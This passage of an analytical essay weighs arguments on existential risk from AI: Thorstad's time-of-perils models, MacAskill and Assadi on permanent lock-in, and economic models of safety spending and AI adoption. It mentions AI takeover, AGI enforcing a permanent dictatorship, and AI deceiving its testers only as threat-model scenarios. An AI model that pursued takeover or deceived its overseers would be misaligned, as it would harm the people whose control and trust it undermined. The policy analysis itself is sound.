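The philosopher David Thorstad examines that last assumption in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He accepts for the sake of argument that future people count fully and that expected value is the right guide. He then shows that high risk can undermine the case for giving existential threats priority, although most people take it as a reason to prioritize them.

Let v be the value of one century of human life, and let r be the chance that humanity dies out in any given century. Suppose both stay the same forever. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

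v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth only 4v if r is 20 per cent, which is close to Ord's estimate, and 999v if r is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without affecting later risks. If humanity gets through the century, it gains v for this century and a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The action raises the chance of getting through by f × r. Its value is therefore

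f × r × v/r = f × v

The r cancels out. If r is 20 per cent and f is 10 per cent, the action lowers the risk from 20 to 18 per cent. This raises humanity's chance of a future worth 5v by 2 percentage points, so the action is worth 0.1v. If r is 2 per cent, the same proportional cut raises the chance by only 0.2 percentage points, but the future is worth 50v, so the action is again worth 0.1v. However high the risk is, eliminating it for this century cannot be worth more than one century of human life.

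The pessimist's case is even weaker if we compare equal numbers of percentage points, which some people will say is fairer because going from 20 to 10 per cent is harder than going from 2 to 1. Each percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher. If 8 billion people are alive at any time and each lives about a century, v is roughly 8 billion lives, and at a risk of 20 per cent v/r is 40 billion. Bostrom's reduction of a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 400 lives, compared with 100 million using his lowest figure for the future.

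An action that really reduced the risk by 10 per cent would be worth a tenth of a century, or a decade of everything that everyone alive does and enjoys. That would make it more valuable than almost any other project. The objection most weakens claims about tiny reductions. In Thorstad's example, cutting the risk by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century. Lifting several people out of poverty might do more good than that.

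He also tries more generous assumptions. If the Nth century from now is N times as good as this one, the 10 per cent cut is worth 0.5v at a 20 per cent risk. If value grows with the cube of N, as it might if humanity spread through space in every direction, the cut is worth 60.5v. That is a lot, but with the same growth the cut would be worth 75 million v if the risk were 0.2 per cent, so pessimism about risk weakens the argument more when value is assumed to grow faster. If value did not grow, even an institution that reduced the risk by 10 per cent in every century forever would add only about 0.56v. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), Thorstad later argued that leading estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are substantially too high, perhaps by enough to threaten the case for doing it.

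### The time of perils

The best way to hold both that existential risk is high and that the future is very valuable is to suppose that the risk will fall. According to the time of perils hypothesis, humanity faces great danger for a few centuries and then, if it survives, becomes very safe. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilizations on many planets discovering science, gaining the power to destroy themselves, and then either learning to limit its use or dying out.

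Suppose the perilous period lasts N centuries, and let S be the value of the safe future that follows. Thorstad shows that cutting this century's risk by the fraction f is then worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

The first term is the extra value during the perilous period, which cannot exceed v. The second is the increase in the chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of safety, which can be enormous. The table gives the value of a 10 per cent cut in risk when the risk during the perilous period is 20 per cent per century.

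| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

The case for putting existential threats first requires the period of danger to be short and the safety afterwards to be extreme. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first has a 64 per cent chance of a long life and should spend heavily on surviving. The second will almost certainly die whatever happens, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

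If the dangerous period is short, a higher risk again strengthens the case for prevention. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1 per cent, cutting the present risk by a tenth is worth about 2v when that risk is 2 per cent and 16v when it is 20 per cent. So Ord and Bostrom can consistently say that the danger is great and that reducing it matters enormously only if they have good reason to expect safety soon.

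Thorstad doubts that existential risk will soon fall sharply. Pessimists think the risk is high because new technologies are so destructive, and technology will presumably become more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, and Ord lists virtues that a civilization could acquire, such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains why this would happen quickly or how it would reduce the risk so much. A world government would have twenty times as many people to protect as a country with 5 per cent of the world's population, and perhaps twenty times as much reason to protect them. But the risk would have to fall by a factor of 200 to go from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent. He also doubts that a growth model, in which richer societies buy more safety, fits risks that come from technology itself.

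Settling other planets would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only one in ten thousand over the next century. An AI capable of taking over the Earth could probably take over a Mars colony easily too. Distant star systems might be harder for it to reach, but people will not settle those for many millennia.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the perils, because the question is too large for his paper, but it is the most important possibility for anyone worried about AI. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, explains one way it could happen. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, could enforce a constitution forever, because software can copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places, and check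 its present goals against the originals. Such an authority might prevent every later engineered plague and rogue laboratory, but it might also prevent every later change of government. The safety that would make surviving this century so valuable could therefore come from a permanent dictatorship, which most definitions count as an existential catastrophe.

The hypothesis is unproven, but the case for priority does not require certainty about it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that two perilous centuries will be followed by a risk of 0.01 per cent per century, and a 90 per cent chance that the danger will stay constant. The 10 per cent cut in risk is then worth 0.1 × 160v + 0.9 × 0.1v, or about 16v. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post replying to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to call survival for a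 billion years either very likely or very unlikely. Even a constant risk of 0.1 per cent per century would make surviving that long all but impossible.

The post also covers disagreement about the level of constant risk. The economist Nicholas Stern used a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction per year, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks is at least ten times too high. If the two estimates are equally credible, we should average the lengths of the futures they imply. Stern's rate gives an expected future of about 1,000 years and a rate ten times lower gives 10,000, so the average is 5,500 years. This implies an annual risk of about 0.018 per cent, much closer to Ng's figure. Uncertainty about the risk raises the expected value of the future because the optimistic possibilities last so much longer.

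### Tiny probabilities and low bars

Averaging over possibilities can give very unlikely scenarios too much influence. If later risk were one in a million per century, a 10 per cent cut in today's risk would be worth about 16,000v in the two-century case, and someone who gave that scenario only one chance in a thousand would still get 16v from it. A more extreme scenario with a smaller probability could easily outweigh this one. Philosophers call the problem fanaticism. In its best-known form, Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you with a vast amount of good. However little you trust him, he can always name an amount large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet.

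One response is to put an upper limit on how much good there can be. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this also has odd results, since the value of saving a life today would depend on how many happy people lived in ancient societies or live on distant planets. Another response is to deny that the probabilities in question are tiny. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by AI at 10 per cent is not relying on a tiny probability. But even when the risk is large, the chance that a particular person reduces it can be minute, and that chance is what matters to a donor choosing between an AI laboratory's safety team and a malaria charity. A government or a large company can change the odds by more, so it has less reason to worry about fanaticism.

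In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price draws on ordinary safety practice to argue that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that said people should stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already poses risks, and that contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion.

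Price compares this attitude with NASA's before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers at Thiokol warned that rubber seals in the boosters could fail in cold weather, and recommended delaying the launch. NASA officials were appalled by the recommendation, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but its engineers thought the risk was about one in 100.

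People normally set unequal burdens of proof when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Emergency rooms treat many healthy patients for suspected heart attacks because sending home someone who is having one would be far worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price concludes that people who want to set aside existential risk from AI must meet a very high standard of proof, while those who want it investigated need only meet a low one. This holds even with eminent scientists on both sides. His argument compares seven deaths with eight billion, so it does not depend on the size of the future population, and Thorstad's objection does not apply to it.

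Price admits that the principle could forbid almost anything if people were free to invent disasters, an objection known as Pascal's mugging. He would rely on the judgement of experts, and he thinks AI experts give probabilities that are too high for the objection to apply. This answer works well for deciding what to investigate, since a false alarm then wastes only some salaries and computing time. Deciding what to prohibit is harder. Price suggests commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very rough guide to the most risk anyone should accept. No developer could demonstrate that level of safety for a kind of machine that has never existed, so the standard would amount to a ban on building it, and a mistaken ban could delay medical progress by decades. Price's principle is a reason to pay attention to existential risks, but deciding whether to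 prohibit a technology still requires weighing the benefits of a ban against its harms.

### Futures that are neither saved nor lost

MacAskill and Assadi accept much more of Bostrom's outlook than Thorstad does. They start from strong longtermism, the view that what matters most about our most important decisions is their effect on the long-term future. But they reject maxipok because it divides futures into only two groups, those with an existential catastrophe and those without one.

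In their main example, advanced bioweapons allow small terrorist groups to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also permanently reduce cultural diversity and increase control over citizens, making the future 5 per cent worse. Let P be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The gain from an action, compared with doing nothing useful, is

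(P with the action − P without) × K without + P with the action × (K with the action − K without)

If the future without the world government is worth 100, the gain from having it is 0.01 × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = −4. Someone following maxipok would count only the first term and so choose the world government, even though the overall result is worse. With these values, the government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5 per cent.

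The same reasoning lets us compare reducing the risk of extinction with improving the future. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival from 80 to 82 per cent, which increases the expected value of the future by 2.5 per cent. Making every future century 2.5 per cent better would have the same expected value, whether the future is worth 4v or 4 million v. If the risk were only 2 per cent, an improvement of about 0.2 per cent would match the value of cutting it by a tenth. People who think extinction is unlikely therefore have more reason to focus on improving the future than those who accept Ord's estimate of one in six.

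Maxipok would still be a good rule if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best achievable. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim Dichotomy, and Bostrom himself said that his concept is most useful when likely futures divide this way. He suggested that many reasonably good civilizations would gradually approach the best course. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this, because an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Even generous people with more wealth than they could spend on themselves might use it to build endless temples.

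An upper limit on value might also support Dichotomy, because many different futures would then come close to the limit. A world of a hundred billion free and very happy people seems nearly ideal. But it is hard to believe that the badness of suffering has a similar limit, since ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad. If only goodness is limited, a minuscule chance of filling the universe with misery could make humanity's survival bad in expectation, and the argument would then not support maxipok.

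The remaining argument is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than most other uses, so that any future without it would be nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy he found in love. But most people in their informal polls would refuse a gamble with equal chances of death and an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. Even if the claim is true, different groups may control different parts of space. If one group used its half ideally and the other wasted its own, the future would be about half as good as it could be.

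A critic could answer that only extinction has permanent effects, and that every other change will fade over millions of years. MacAskill and Assadi reply that lock-in is at least as likely as extinction this century. A dictator who expects to rule for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and then use AGI to stay in power forever. The division of space might also be permanent if settled star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. They add that anyone who believed only extinction has permanent effects would have little reason to work on keeping AI under control, because an AI that replaced humanity would still be a civilization of human origin.

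Part of this dispute is about where the threshold for an existential catastrophe lies. A lock-in that destroyed nine-tenths of the future's value would be an existential catastrophe at either of Greaves's thresholds, so preventing it is already a priority under maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi have found a real gap in maxipok where the loss is smaller but permanent, as when a constitution denies rights to conscious machines or gives one country a lasting advantage. But whether people can predict and influence such outcomes well enough is at least as uncertain as whether they can reduce the risk of extinction.

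### What to work on

Someone who accepts maxipok and expects AI to be the main danger will concentrate on preventing a takeover by AI systems or by people using them. In 2002, Bostrom also proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. The idea is attractive because it does not require stopping progress. A country could pay for vaccines and air filters before engineered viruses become easy to make, or for ways of detecting deception in AI systems before those systems become much more capable.

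It isn't always clear which technologies are protective. A machine that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Ord thinks developing such a machine would probably increase the danger, because its mining and military uses would make a harmful deflection more likely than a helpful one. Many methods for making AI more reliable pose the same problem, because companies also use them to make more powerful products. A funder would have to consider how a protective technology changes the behaviour of everyone who obtains it.

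Thorstad's argument supports more ordinary comparisons of cost and benefit. If the danger is high and will stay high, resources saved for the distant future may never reach anyone, so helping people alive today becomes relatively more important. He sees this as good news for consequentialists, whom critics accuse of demanding that people neglect poverty and racial injustice for the sake of the far future. He does not want to abandon work on existential risk, because some of it may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to people now alive.

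Followers of MacAskill and Assadi would spend more on how power is distributed and who gets to make irreversible decisions. MacAskill and Assadi recommend preventing any one country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AGI, and they would consider international limits on computing power to give people more time to deliberate. Important treaties could be written to expire unless governments renewed them, and a temporary ban could stop anyone from claiming resources in space too early. Several of these measures would also reduce the risk of takeover. The two approaches differ on proposals such as a world government with the power to enforce safety, which a follower of maxipok might welcome.

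Work on present harms need not compete with work on existential threats. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Many researchers would agree with that definition if asked, but they often reserve the name for catastrophic risks from future systems and treat bias, privacy and economic harm as separate subjects. This boundary affects who gets funding, who reads whose work, and whom politicians invite to give evidence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers on both kinds of harm to work together more closely and funders to judge each project on its merits.

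That last recommendation leaves the question of priority open. Someone who thinks preventing extinction is worth 16,000 years of human life will judge projects very differently from someone who thinks it is worth ten, even if both call all the work "AI safety". A shared field would still make it easier to find projects that both consider valuable. For example, research into what happens inside AI systems could help show whether a lending program discriminates against some applicants, and whether a much more capable system is deceiving its testers.

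## Economic models of a technology that could end humanity

Thorstad, MacAskill and Bostrom disagree about existential risk largely because they disagree about the distant future. Some economists have left the distant future out and ask what people alive today would pay to avoid a small chance of death, as a transport ministry does before it installs a crash barrier. If that calculation can include extinction, the economic and existential ways of managing AI conflict much less than they seem to.

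### The price of a small risk of death

Most governments that write safety rules compare money with lives by using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount they will spend to prevent one expected death. Suppose that 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a fire, and each would pay $1,000 for an alarm that removes the risk. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is roughly the figure American agencies use. That figure describes how people treat small risks and does not apply to certain death, which hardly anyone would accept for $10 million.

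The same arithmetic applies when everyone faces the risk at once. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $86,000). Jones (2025) starts from this calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. Spread over twenty years, the sum is about 5 per cent of GDP a year, though this doesn't account for how much the spending would reduce the risk.

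At this rate, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would justify spending $3.4 billion. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a similar argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. As Jones summarizes it, standard cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending on existential risk even if future generations have no weight. Someone with a person-affecting view can therefore accept the argument. Thorstad's objection does not apply to it, because it does not depend on the length of the future.

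Jones's other benchmark is Covid-19. The pandemic killed about 0.3 per cent of those at risk, and Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP, mostly by staying at home and closing businesses. If a catastrophe from AI is at least as likely to kill each of them as the pandemic was, similar spending might be reasonable. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4 per cent was the right amount. An earlier paper by Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that it would be worth paying 28 per cent of a year's GDP to avoid a mortality rate of 0.44 per cent.

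### How much to spend on safety

Jones's model has a single "representative agent" who stands for everybody. The agent has an income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk from AI, and consumes the rest, c. At the end of a period of about ten years, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If they survive, the remaining years of life are worth V. The agent chooses x to maximize

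u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

where u(c) is the wellbeing that consumption brings and β is a discount for having to wait. At the best choice, the last dollar spent on safety does exactly as much good as it would have done in the shops. With s as the share of income spent on safety, this condition becomes

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones suggests that it is at least 0.01. That is a modest assumption, since doubling the budget would then reduce a 1 per cent risk only to about 0.993 per cent. He takes 1 per cent as the risk, and values the remaining life of an average American at 180 years of consumption, which is $10 million divided by $56,000. The product is

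0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

so it could be right to spend at least 1.8 per cent of GDP. Jones had called this "likely optimal" in his draft of January 2025, and in March he wrote only that it "could be".

Future generations count for nothing in this estimate or in Jones's baseline. The agent is selfish and wants to live.

For more exact results, Jones assumes that spending can eliminate at most half of the 1 per cent risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of the risk. The best level of spending is then 15.8 per cent of GDP in each of the ten years. Most of the increase from 1.8 per cent comes from higher effectiveness, which is 0.275 at this level of spending instead of the cautious 0.01.

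| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| The initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can eliminate only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
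| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best amount to spend on reducing the risk can also be zero if spending is one-fifth as effective as in the baseline, or if the risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent. In either case, even the first dollar does more good when spent on consumption.

Because all these inputs are guesses, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 per cent, the avoidable share of that risk from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent. When the range of risks was extended to 10 per cent, average spending rose to 20.7 per cent. These figures come from the March 2025 draft. The main conclusion, that spending at least 1 per cent a year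 is justified in most of the cases considered, also appears in the abstract of the chapter Jones later published.

### Ten years of spending

The calibrated percentages look too high given Jones's own inputs. He estimates that the agent would pay at most 60 per cent of one year's GDP to remove all the avoidable risk. But spending 15.8 per cent a year for ten years adds up to 158 per cent of a year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. In his slides of August 2025, Jones states that spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person, far less than the $86,000 it costs.

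Jones appears to count ten years of protection but only one year of cost. If the agent pays for all ten years and the other baseline values stay the same, the best level of spending is zero. The best level becomes positive when the risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent. At 5 per cent, the median answer to one question in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, it is about 8 per cent of GDP a year. Most of the simulated runs would also give zero spending if the risk is capped at 2 per cent, which would contradict the claim about most cases.

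The rough estimate of 1.8 per cent of GDP also shrinks when spread over ten years, to 0.18 per cent a year, or about $56 billion for the United States. On the last slide, Jones calls spending of the same order, a third of 1 per cent or about $100 billion, "straightforward to justify". Such sums are easier to defend than 15.8 per cent of GDP because the first projects in a neglected field are often the best. A selfish agent can justify the larger sums only by believing either that the risk is well above 1 per cent or that safety research works better than Jones assumes.

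The correction does not affect the method. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can put a finite price on extinction. That price depends on how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone and whether anything can be done about it, the same two questions that people worried about superintelligence argue over.

### Trading growth against survival

Spending on safety assumes that AI will arrive. In an earlier working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked whether to develop AI at all. Jones (2024) is the journal version.

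The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. Wellbeing rises without limit as people get richer if γ is 1, though ever more slowly, but it has a ceiling if γ is 2. On the scale Jones uses, a year of life for the average American now scores 6, and with a γ of 2 no amount of consumption could raise it above 7.

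In Jones's simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year of use. Another year of use is worthwhile if the 10 per cent gain in consumption exceeds 1 per cent of the value of life, which is true when a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption. In the United States today, a year of life is worth $250,000, or about six times annual consumption of about $40,000.

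In the model, people value their lives more as they get richer, so at some point they should stop running the AI. When they should stop depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If the extinction risk is 1 per cent a year and γ is 1, they should run the AI for forty years, by which time consumption is 55 times as high and the total risk is one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, they should stop once they value a year of life at five years' consumption. Americans already value it at more than that, so they should not start at all, even if γ is 1. When γ is 1, raising the yearly risk from 1 to 2 per cent, a difference no survey could reliably detect, therefore cuts the best period of use from forty years to none.

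In a second model, the whole risk comes at once when people adopt the technology. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking for growth of 10 per cent a year instead of the usual 2, and for a "singularity" in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. He also considers an AI that cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
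|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, infinite consumption raises the score for a year of life only from 6 to 7. After discounting, ordinary growth would have provided half of that gain anyway. The other half is one-fourteenth of the value of the future, or 7.1 per cent. If γ is 3, people should refuse infinite consumption when it comes with a 3 per cent chance of extinction. These results come from standard economics with common assumptions, so an economic treatment need not favour growth.

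The value of γ is disputed. Lashkari, in a *Discussion* of Jones's paper on spending, cites studies of how much more people pay for safety as their incomes rise. In Jones's framework, these studies imply a γ of only 0.3 to 0.8, and people with a γ below 1 would accept almost any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones uses a higher γ because he finds that conclusion unappealing, so he chooses the most important number in the model partly because of the answer it gives. He also seems to have become more cautious about the results. His 2025 slides put the acceptable risk at 2 per cent or less for a γ of either 2 or 3, lower than the 4.9 per cent in the working paper.

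### Why longer lives change the answer

An AI that could speed up growth fivefold might also cure cancer and heart disease. In the table, that possibility raises the acceptable risk from under 5 per cent to more than 25 per cent. Extra years of life, unlike extra consumption, do not lose their value as people get richer. Jones explains that lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units", because a death from cancer counts the same as a death caused by AI.

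The size of the effect follows from the discounting. Jones discounts future years by 1 per cent a year, and people also have a 1 per cent chance of dying each year, so the total discount rate is 2 per cent. At that rate, a steady yearly benefit is worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 times its yearly value. If the death rate falls by half, the total rate becomes 1.5 per cent and the benefit is worth about 67 times its yearly value. Since 50 is three-quarters of 67, people could accept a 25 per cent chance of losing everything in exchange for the lower death rate and break even.

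Caring more about the future can raise the acceptable risk further if AI also lengthens lives. With infinite consumption and a γ of 2, a much lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent if AI halves the death rate, because every later generation would live longer too. If AI does nothing for health, the same change in the discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction destroys more when the future counts for more. Bostrom and Ord would object strongly to the 91 per cent figure, even though it comes from the concern for future people that they recommend.

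The result depends on treating extinction as a very large number of individual deaths. In Jones's model, the certain death of 1 per cent of Americans, or 3.4 million people, is as bad as a 1 per cent chance that all of them die. Jones admits that many people would not treat the two as equal, and that the acceptable risk could be lower for those who don't. Parfit would not have treated them as equal, because 99 per cent of people would survive the first disaster and humanity would continue.

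In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024) changed how the planner values population size and kept the rest of the framework. If AI doubles population growth from 1 to 2 per cent a year and every additional person counts fully, the acceptable risk is 52 per cent. If each additional person counts for less as the population grows, it can fall to 8 per cent. The economics is nearly identical in the two cases, so the gap comes from population ethics, which the economic approach had seemed to avoid.

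The economic and existential approaches agree when the question is how much to spend on making AI safer. They disagree about whether to accept a large chance of extinction in return for longer lives, because economists measure both in the same units, while many people think no benefit could justify risking an irreversible end to everything.

### Whether to go faster or slower

Slowing down AI as a precaution can also add risk, because it can leave people exposed for longer to existing dangers such as nuclear weapons. Suppose that present technology carries a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year until people develop a defence against it. The total risk is about 18 per cent if the defence takes 200 years to develop, but under 10 per cent if it takes 100.

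Aschenbrenner (2020) added that people become more willing to pay for safety as they get richer. In his model, existential risk rises and then falls as the economy grows, much like the Kuznets curve economists have long used to describe pollution. Humanity would now be in the time of perils because it is rich enough to build dangerous technology but too poor to spend enough on controlling it. Faster growth would raise the risk at first and lower it in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner developed both arguments in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), and concluded in a later version (2025) that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

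This partly answers Thorstad, who had doubted that a growth model could explain why existential risk would fall. It is a weaker argument for hurrying AI, because the 2024 paper concerns acceleration that is neutral between sectors, so that protective technology speeds up along with the dangerous kind. Accelerating AI alone is a different case. The argument also depends on somebody using wealth to reduce risk. In a forum discussion of the first version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are; Switzerland's wealth does not make Russia and the United States disarm.

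Whether faster development reduces risk depends on the type of risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) borrows Bostrom's distinction between state risk and step risk. State risk comes from living with a technology and builds up over time, so getting through a dangerous stage quickly reduces it. Step risk comes from taking the next step, such as training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows. Going faster does not reduce step risk, which includes much of what people fear from superintelligence.

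Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman are more cautious in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). By Jones's account, they show that when a technology has large benefits and large costs, delaying adoption can be best if the costs are irreversible. For example, a hypothetical technology might bring benefits of 10 a year for twenty years but have a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous and causing a loss of 1,000.

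- Adopting it at once is worth 0.95 × 200 − 0.05 × 1,000, or 140.
- Waiting two years to find out whether it is dangerous, and adopting it only if it is safe, is worth 0.95 × 180, or 171.

Immediate adoption passes the usual cost-benefit test, but waiting is better. If people could withdraw a dangerous technology after losing only 50, adopting at once would be worth 187.5 and waiting would be a mistake. So irreversibility, which Bostrom treats as the distinguishing feature of an existential problem, already has a place in economic theory. The example also assumes that two years of waiting will reveal the danger. If nobody learns anything during the pause, waiting loses 19 and brings no benefit.

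The main unknown in Gan's model is how much people could learn during a pause. A laboratory divides its growing supply of computing power among customers, research into stronger models, and research into safety. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling, and to delay AI by no more than a year so that rivals do not catch up. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. If the laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes about three months, and the full reduction takes about 17 months. Development can last 30 months at most. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, and nobody has measured its productivity in this way.

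The best plan Gan finds is to do safety research first and then develop the models at the original pace. Computing power quadruples in a year in this scenario, so a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to keep that pace, and can use the rest to continue the safety work. If safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to fulfil both promises, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent. Customers get no AI services for the first two years, and lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of services overall.

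Gan took these inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and sceptics will not accept a starting risk of 75 per cent. Even people who do accept it may find 8 per cent too high. Jones's planner would not accept a risk that high for rapid growth if γ is 2, unless AI also lengthened lives.

### Guessed inputs and fat tails

These economists take the chance that AI will kill everyone from surveys or choose a round number, and none claims to know it. Their models also assume how the harm comes about. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes Jones and others for assuming that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have to help or harm them.

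The effect of spending is even harder to estimate than the risk, which people have at least been surveyed about. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* pointed out that people who work on AI safety often accuse one another of making the danger worse, and feared that a sudden $100 billion a year might do net harm. In Jones's model, spending can be wasted but can't do harm. That assumption is wrong if some safety research also helps companies build stronger AI models, as Ord's asteroid example would suggest.

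One way to handle unknown probabilities is to average them. Suppose someone thinks the risk from AI is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent. The average is 3.7 per cent, so with a γ of 2 the planner in *The A.I. Dilemma* would develop AI to get 10 per cent growth. Lashkari raises ambiguity aversion as an alternative, in which people judge each action by the worst probability they consider plausible. A planner who did this would use 10 per cent and decide not to develop AI. Economists take both rules seriously, and neither requires new information about AI.

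The economist Martin Weitzman concluded in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can give arbitrary results for dangers with "fat tails", meaning that extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. A 10 per cent chance of losing $1 trillion, for example, is an expected loss of $100 billion. If each doubling of the loss is ten times less likely, all the worse possibilities together add only $25 billion. If each doubling is only half as likely, each one adds another $100 billion, and the total keeps growing as the analyst includes larger losses. The result then depends almost entirely on where the analyst stops.

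In Jones's models, nobody can lose more than a life, so the expected loss is always finite and can be calculated. This limit excludes outcomes that might be worse than death, such as a permanent dictatorship in which most people are miserable. The models also exclude catastrophes in which nobody dies, such as the mass unemployment, concentrated power, and loss of self-fulfilment through work that Lashkari names. They would count the comfortable disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear as no loss, because nobody dies.

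*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls these models "indispensable" but argues that a focus on consumption, utility or survival alone leaves out much of what would make life after advanced AI good. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that an economy organized around growth is itself likely to increase existential risk. They want the economy to aim for enough instead of the maximum, and to cap resource use. Jones's results give them some support, since extra consumption is worth very little to rich people when γ is 2, but people in poor countries still have much to gain from growth.

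### Who gains and who bears the risk

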